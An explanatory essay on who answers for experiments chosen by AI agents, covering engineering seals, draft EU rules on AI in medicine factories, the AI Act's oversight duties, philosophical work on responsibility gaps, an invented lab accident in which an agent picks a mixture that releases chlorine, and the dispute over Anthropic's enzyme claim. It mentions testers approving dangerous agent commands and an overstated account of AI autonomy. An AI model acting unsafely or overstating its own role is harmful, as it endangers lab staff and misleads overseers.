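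Suppose an agent has run 122 tests in a water tunnel like Westlake's and written the report, and an engineer wants to use the results to protect a bridge cable. An engineer who first reads the report on the day of signing isn't in responsible charge. An engineer is probably in responsible charge if they chose the range of flow speeds, insisted on a baseline at every spacing and decided after each round whether the evidence was good enough, even if the agent picked the individual frequencies. That engineer could explain to a colleague why those tests were sufficient, whereas saying that the software chose them would not pass California's test.

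Most research never reaches this stage. A university doesn't need an engineer's seal to crush plastic tubes, and many states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products. The duties arise when a design based on the results needs a seal, perhaps years later. An engineer can't supervise tests that are already finished, so a laboratory that expects such a use should involve one early.

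### Rules written for AI

The EU and PIC/S, a group of national authorities that inspect medicine manufacturers, have drafted detailed rules on which decisions software may make in medicine factories. Under the draft, *Annex 22*, a manufacturer could use a trained model for critical tasks only if the model has stopped learning and always gives the same output for the same input. Critical tasks are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The draft therefore excludes large language models from these tasks.

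A Bayesian optimiser in a closed loop would fail as well, because it updates its model after every experiment. A factory could use a recipe that a self-driving laboratory had found, once people had validated it, but couldn't let the same loop keep adjusting a critical step in production.

Under the draft, a manufacturer that tests a model less thoroughly because an operator makes the final decision would also have to describe the operator's responsibility and monitor the operator's performance, as it would for any other manual task. This condition is sensible because, without monitoring, the manufacturer would know only that somebody clicked "approve", and paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved many dangerous commands.

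The draft also requires a model to do at least as well as the process it replaces, so the manufacturer must first measure how well its people do. Few self-driving laboratories could meet that condition today, because few have measured how often their own experts misread a result.

Annex 22 is still a draft in December 2026. The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025, according to NSF's *Revised EU- PIC/S GMP on Documentation, Computer Systems and AI* (2025), and the European Medicines Agency received about 1,300 comments (EMA, 2026). The comments suggested some support for allowing generative AI, so the agency is reconsidering the exclusion. For a workshop it organised in the summer, the agency asked experts whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of safeguards and human oversight would be sufficient, according to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026). Publication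 is planned for early 2027, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) from a meeting in June.

The EU's AI Act, a general law in force since August 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Their makers must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, disregard their output and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most listed uses. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

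Most self-driving laboratories fall outside these duties for two reasons. Article 2 exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and the Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, education and policing but not choosing experiments. The exemption seems to fit Eve. It is less clear for an agent built on GPT-5, since OpenAI didn't develop that model solely for research. Even without the exemption, the agent would be high-risk only if its use were on the list or it served as a safety component in certain regulated products.

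If an experiment in a university laboratory goes wrong, the AI Act is therefore unlikely to settle who should have prevented it. Ordinary workplace law is more useful. In the United States, for example, the federal safety standard for laboratories requires employers to specify which procedures need their prior approval. An employer could require it for any campaign in which software chooses the mixtures.

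### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Some philosophers think the difficulty goes deeper than missing rules. Andreas Matthias set out the best-known argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004). It runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee its behaviour and had enough control over it.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer says how it will behave. An operator who uses it as intended can rely on this, and if the machine then misbehaves, the manufacturer is at fault.
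3. A machine that goes on learning changes its behaviour in use, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict or control what it will do.
4. When such a machine causes harm, there may be nobody whom it would be fair to hold responsible.

Matthias thought that society had to either give up these machines, which was hardly realistic, or face a gap in responsibility that the usual ideas could not fill.

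In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a human operator can wrongly absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the operators believed it was closed because of a control panel light that showed only whether the system had sent the command to close it. The operators nevertheless took much of the blame.

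Matthias and Elish could both be right about the same accident. Perhaps nobody deserves the blame, but the laboratory still blames the graduate student who approved the campaign.

### Replies to Matthias

A common reply is that Matthias demands too much foresight. The owner of an aggressive dog can't predict whom it will bite, but is still at fault for letting it run loose in a park. Similarly, people can be negligent in starting a machine even if they couldn't have predicted exactly what it would do. Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) and argues that our practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology.

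Someone could also accept responsibility in advance. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens's *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015) proposes this for autonomous weapons. A person of sufficiently high rank would freely agree to answer for whatever the weapon did, as a condition of holding the post. Study directors already do something similar when they sign. But a signature can settle who must answer for a harm without making that person blameworthy. If the signer is a junior employee who couldn't refuse, the arrangement also creates the crumple zone that Elish described.

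In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for people to have real control over a system. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people in charge, such as avoiding injury. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. The second condition is close to the concern of Leonel, Du and Eyal, who ask how scientists can stay meaningfully engaged with automated discovery rather than merely present.

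Lawyers have a more practical answer, which is to make someone pay even if no one was at fault. A new EU directive on product liability covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. A person injured by defective software can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. Compensation helps the victim but doesn't explain what happened or prevent the next accident. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, distinguishes deserving blame from having to explain oneself, answering to the public, and having a duty to prevent harm. A laboratory can do a lot about the last three even if philosophers never agree about blame.

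### An unsafe mixture within approved limits

An invented case shows how far these ideas help. A university laboratory is looking for a cheap way to remove dye from waste water. An agent chooses the mixtures, and a robot prepares them in a ventilated cabinet. The researcher has approved 12 ingredients, a maximum volume for each and a total of 60 experiments. These ingredients include bleach, as well as hydrochloric acid, which the agent may use to adjust the acidity. For experiment 37, at three in the morning, the agent chooses a mixture that contains both, and it gives off chlorine. A technician opens the cabinet to replace a rack, breathes in the gas and needs hospital treatment.

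No request exceeded a limit, so the software refused nothing. The researcher had thought about each ingredient separately, but 12 ingredients can form

12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs

and 220 combinations of three. Approving the list meant approving all of them.

Matthias's argument applies to experiment 37 but not to the campaign as a whole. Nobody could have known that the agent would choose this mixture on this night, but anyone who considered the pairs would have seen that it might, and even household labels warn against mixing bleach with acid. A chemist could check 66 pairs in an afternoon, and a program with a table of incompatible chemicals could do so almost at once. The fault was in approving or permitting the campaign without that check, so there is no real responsibility gap.

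The case fails Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's first condition. The researcher set limits to keep people safe, but the system responded only to volumes and counts. The second condition is harder to assess if the researcher understands the agent and a colleague understands the chemistry. Each may be unable to judge the campaign alone, so both should review it.

Some popular safeguards would have made little difference. Le Cong, a Stanford scientist who co-founded a company that makes AI systems for laboratories, told GEN that he recommends instructing agents to get human approval for any action not explicitly in the protocol. That helps when an agent is about to depart from the protocol, but this mixture was within it. A chemist making the handover checks that R&D World describes might have caught the mixture, but probably would have missed it at three in the morning after approving 36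 harmless ones.

Small changes to the story would change who is most at fault.

| Added fact | Who then bears more responsibility |
|---|---|
| The software was sold with a check for incompatible chemicals, but it didn't recognise bleach under a brand name | Software maker |
| The researcher had switched that check off to save time | Researcher |
| The laboratory let people open the cabinet before a sensor had tested the air | Laboratory |
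| The university had ignored two earlier reports about the same cabinet | Institution |
| The reaction was unknown to chemistry | Perhaps nobody is to blame, but the employer should still compensate the technician |

The last row comes closest to a true responsibility gap, but a chemist working by hand could have had the same accident with an unknown reaction. A closed loop makes unexpected reactions more likely mainly because it tries more combinations, and more unusual ones. Whoever decides to run it accepts that extra risk. The best protection is a safeguard that works without anyone predicting the reaction, such as an interlock that keeps the cabinet door shut until the air is clean.

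Elish's argument matters most after the accident. The researcher's name is on the approval, so an investigator in a hurry may look no further. A fair investigator would also ask whether she had the training to recognise the danger, the time to look for it and the authority to refuse. If her supervisor had given her 40 campaigns to approve that week, much of the responsibility shifts to the supervisor.

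Legal responsibility for a laboratory accident can extend beyond the person doing the experiment. In December 2008, Sheri Sangji, a research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles, suffered fatal burns while handling a chemical that ignites in air. Prosecutors charged both her professor and the university's governing board with breaking workplace safety law. They dropped the charges against the board in 2012 after it accepted responsibility for the conditions in the laboratory and agreed to safety reforms. The professor reached a separate agreement in 2014 that avoided a trial. No software was involved, but the duties at issue, such as training and protective clothing, did not depend on who had chosen the experiment.

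For the dye laboratory, a reasonable division of duties would be this:

| Who | Before the campaign | After something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Consider what the limits allow in combination, ask for help with unfamiliar hazards, and refuse to approve what nobody has assessed | Stop the campaign, keep the records and report what happened |
| Laboratory | Decide who may approve campaigns, have a qualified second person review hazards, and maintain sensors and interlocks | Suspend similar campaigns until it understands the cause |
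| Software maker | State which dangers the software checks for and which it doesn't, and announce changes that could affect them | Correct the fault and warn other customers |
| Institution | Provide training, safety staff and enough time for reviews, and protect people who refuse to sign | Care for the injured person and investigate everyone's decisions, including its own |

The laboratory and the institution have more responsibility in this scheme than a typical approval screen shows, because they control the working conditions that make the researcher's signature meaningful. But their duties don't excuse a researcher who approves mixing bleach and acid without thinking, since checking that combination requires no special knowledge of AI.

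The table has no row for the agent because the agent can't compensate anyone, lose a licence or be ashamed of what it did. Its developer can retrain it, which may prevent a repeat, but retraining doesn't make anyone answerable to the technician.

### Why an agent can't be an author

Journals exclude AI systems from authorship for much the same reason. Soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, a few papers listed it as an author. *Nature* and *Science* ruled this out in January 2023, and the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, took the same position the following month. It pointed out that software can't take responsibility for a paper, declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright.

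Under the rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which many journals follow, authors must meet four conditions. They must contribute substantially to the work, help to write or critically revise the paper, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all of it. A person who did what GPT-5 did in the Ginkgo experiments could well meet the first condition, but GPT-5 can't meet the condition on accountability.

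Authors are accountable for making sure that someone investigates and resolves questions about accuracy, as A-Lab's team eventually did when it corrected its paper. They don't have to have checked every measurement themselves. No group of authors could personally check 28,000 recipes, but they can keep records that let them trace a doubtful one. If they can't find out why an agent discarded half the data, they can't really accept responsibility for the conclusion.

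A weakness of these rules is that authorship combines credit with accountability. An agent that does work deserving credit isn't named, so readers may assume that the human authors had the idea. Many journals now require authors to disclose their use of AI, but saying that they "used an AI assistant" would be too vague for an automated experiment. Readers need to know which model chose the experiments, what instructions it had and which of its choices people overruled. Regulators will need similar information, but Cong told GEN that it is still unclear how companies should record and report AI's part in experiments when they submit results.

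Patent law raises the same problem with more money at stake. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court ruled that only a human can be an inventor. A company therefore has an incentive to emphasise its scientists' contribution in patent applications and its AI's contribution in advertisements for the model.

### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system

A discovery that Anthropic announced in September 2026 shows how hard it can be to establish who did what. The company wrote in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its model had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The agents searched existing DNA data, and people did the laboratory work afterwards.

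The search concerned reverse transcriptases, enzymes that make DNA from an RNA template. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), about 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They collected more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. One of those 20, found in viruses that infect bacteria, has a known enzyme beside a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new system ART.

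The laboratory tests showed that an infecting virus copies the repeats into short pieces of RNA. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and there is no evidence that it can edit genes, so its resemblance to CRISPR is only a reason to investigate it.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist, says his team had already studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than one. The team hadn't published this work, but it had shared some of it with Claude while writing code and drafting papers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) reports that Mestre worried Anthropic had used the information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART.

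Mestre later told CNN that he wasn't accusing Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and couldn't prove that it had. According to Recul, he thought it more plausible that the search had relied on considerably more human direction and existing knowledge than "autonomous discovery" implies.

Anthropic's own documents give some support to this view. According to the announcement, the scientists were involved only in the initial prompt and the laboratory work. But the technical report, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, describes two phases. The first ran "without human intervention" and ended with reports for human reviewers. In the second, "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code." Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". These statements are compatible if "found" refers only to the first phase. A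 reader who saw only the announcement would still overestimate how much of the whole study the agents did alone.

Outside scientists disagree about how much credit the agents deserve for the first phase. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, whom Recul quotes, thinks such systems do "grunt work" well if specialists direct them, and pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought something had changed, because an agent had taken a broad instruction and decided for itself which patterns in the data were important. Both descriptions can be accurate, since experts chose a family of enzymes in which strange systems were likely to turn up, and the agents then identified one without anyone pointing to it.

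Some biologists object to the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, quotes the view that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what it does. By that standard, nobody has discovered ART yet, including Claude and the team in Copenhagen. But biologists still give credit for the observation of CRISPR's repeats, which came years before they understood them. It seems fair to credit Anthropic's agents with spotting the pattern, if they did so independently, and to give the larger credit to whoever explains it.

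The question of human direction should be the easiest to settle. Anthropic could publish the initial prompt, the agents' complete logs and all 20 reports, and explain how its scientists selected ART for testing. An outside biologist could then see whether the prompt already described the kind of pattern to look for. If other scientists ran the same prompt several times on the same data, they would also learn whether the agents usually find ART or found it once by luck.

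Priority is a separate question, and the evidence for it has to come from Mestre's team in Copenhagen. The team could show its dated drafts and analyses to an independent expert, who could check whether they describe the same repeats and partner gene. Even if they do, both groups could have found the pattern independently, provided Anthropic's account of its training data is correct. Scientists normally give formal credit to whoever publishes first, but a later paper could acknowledge the earlier unpublished work.
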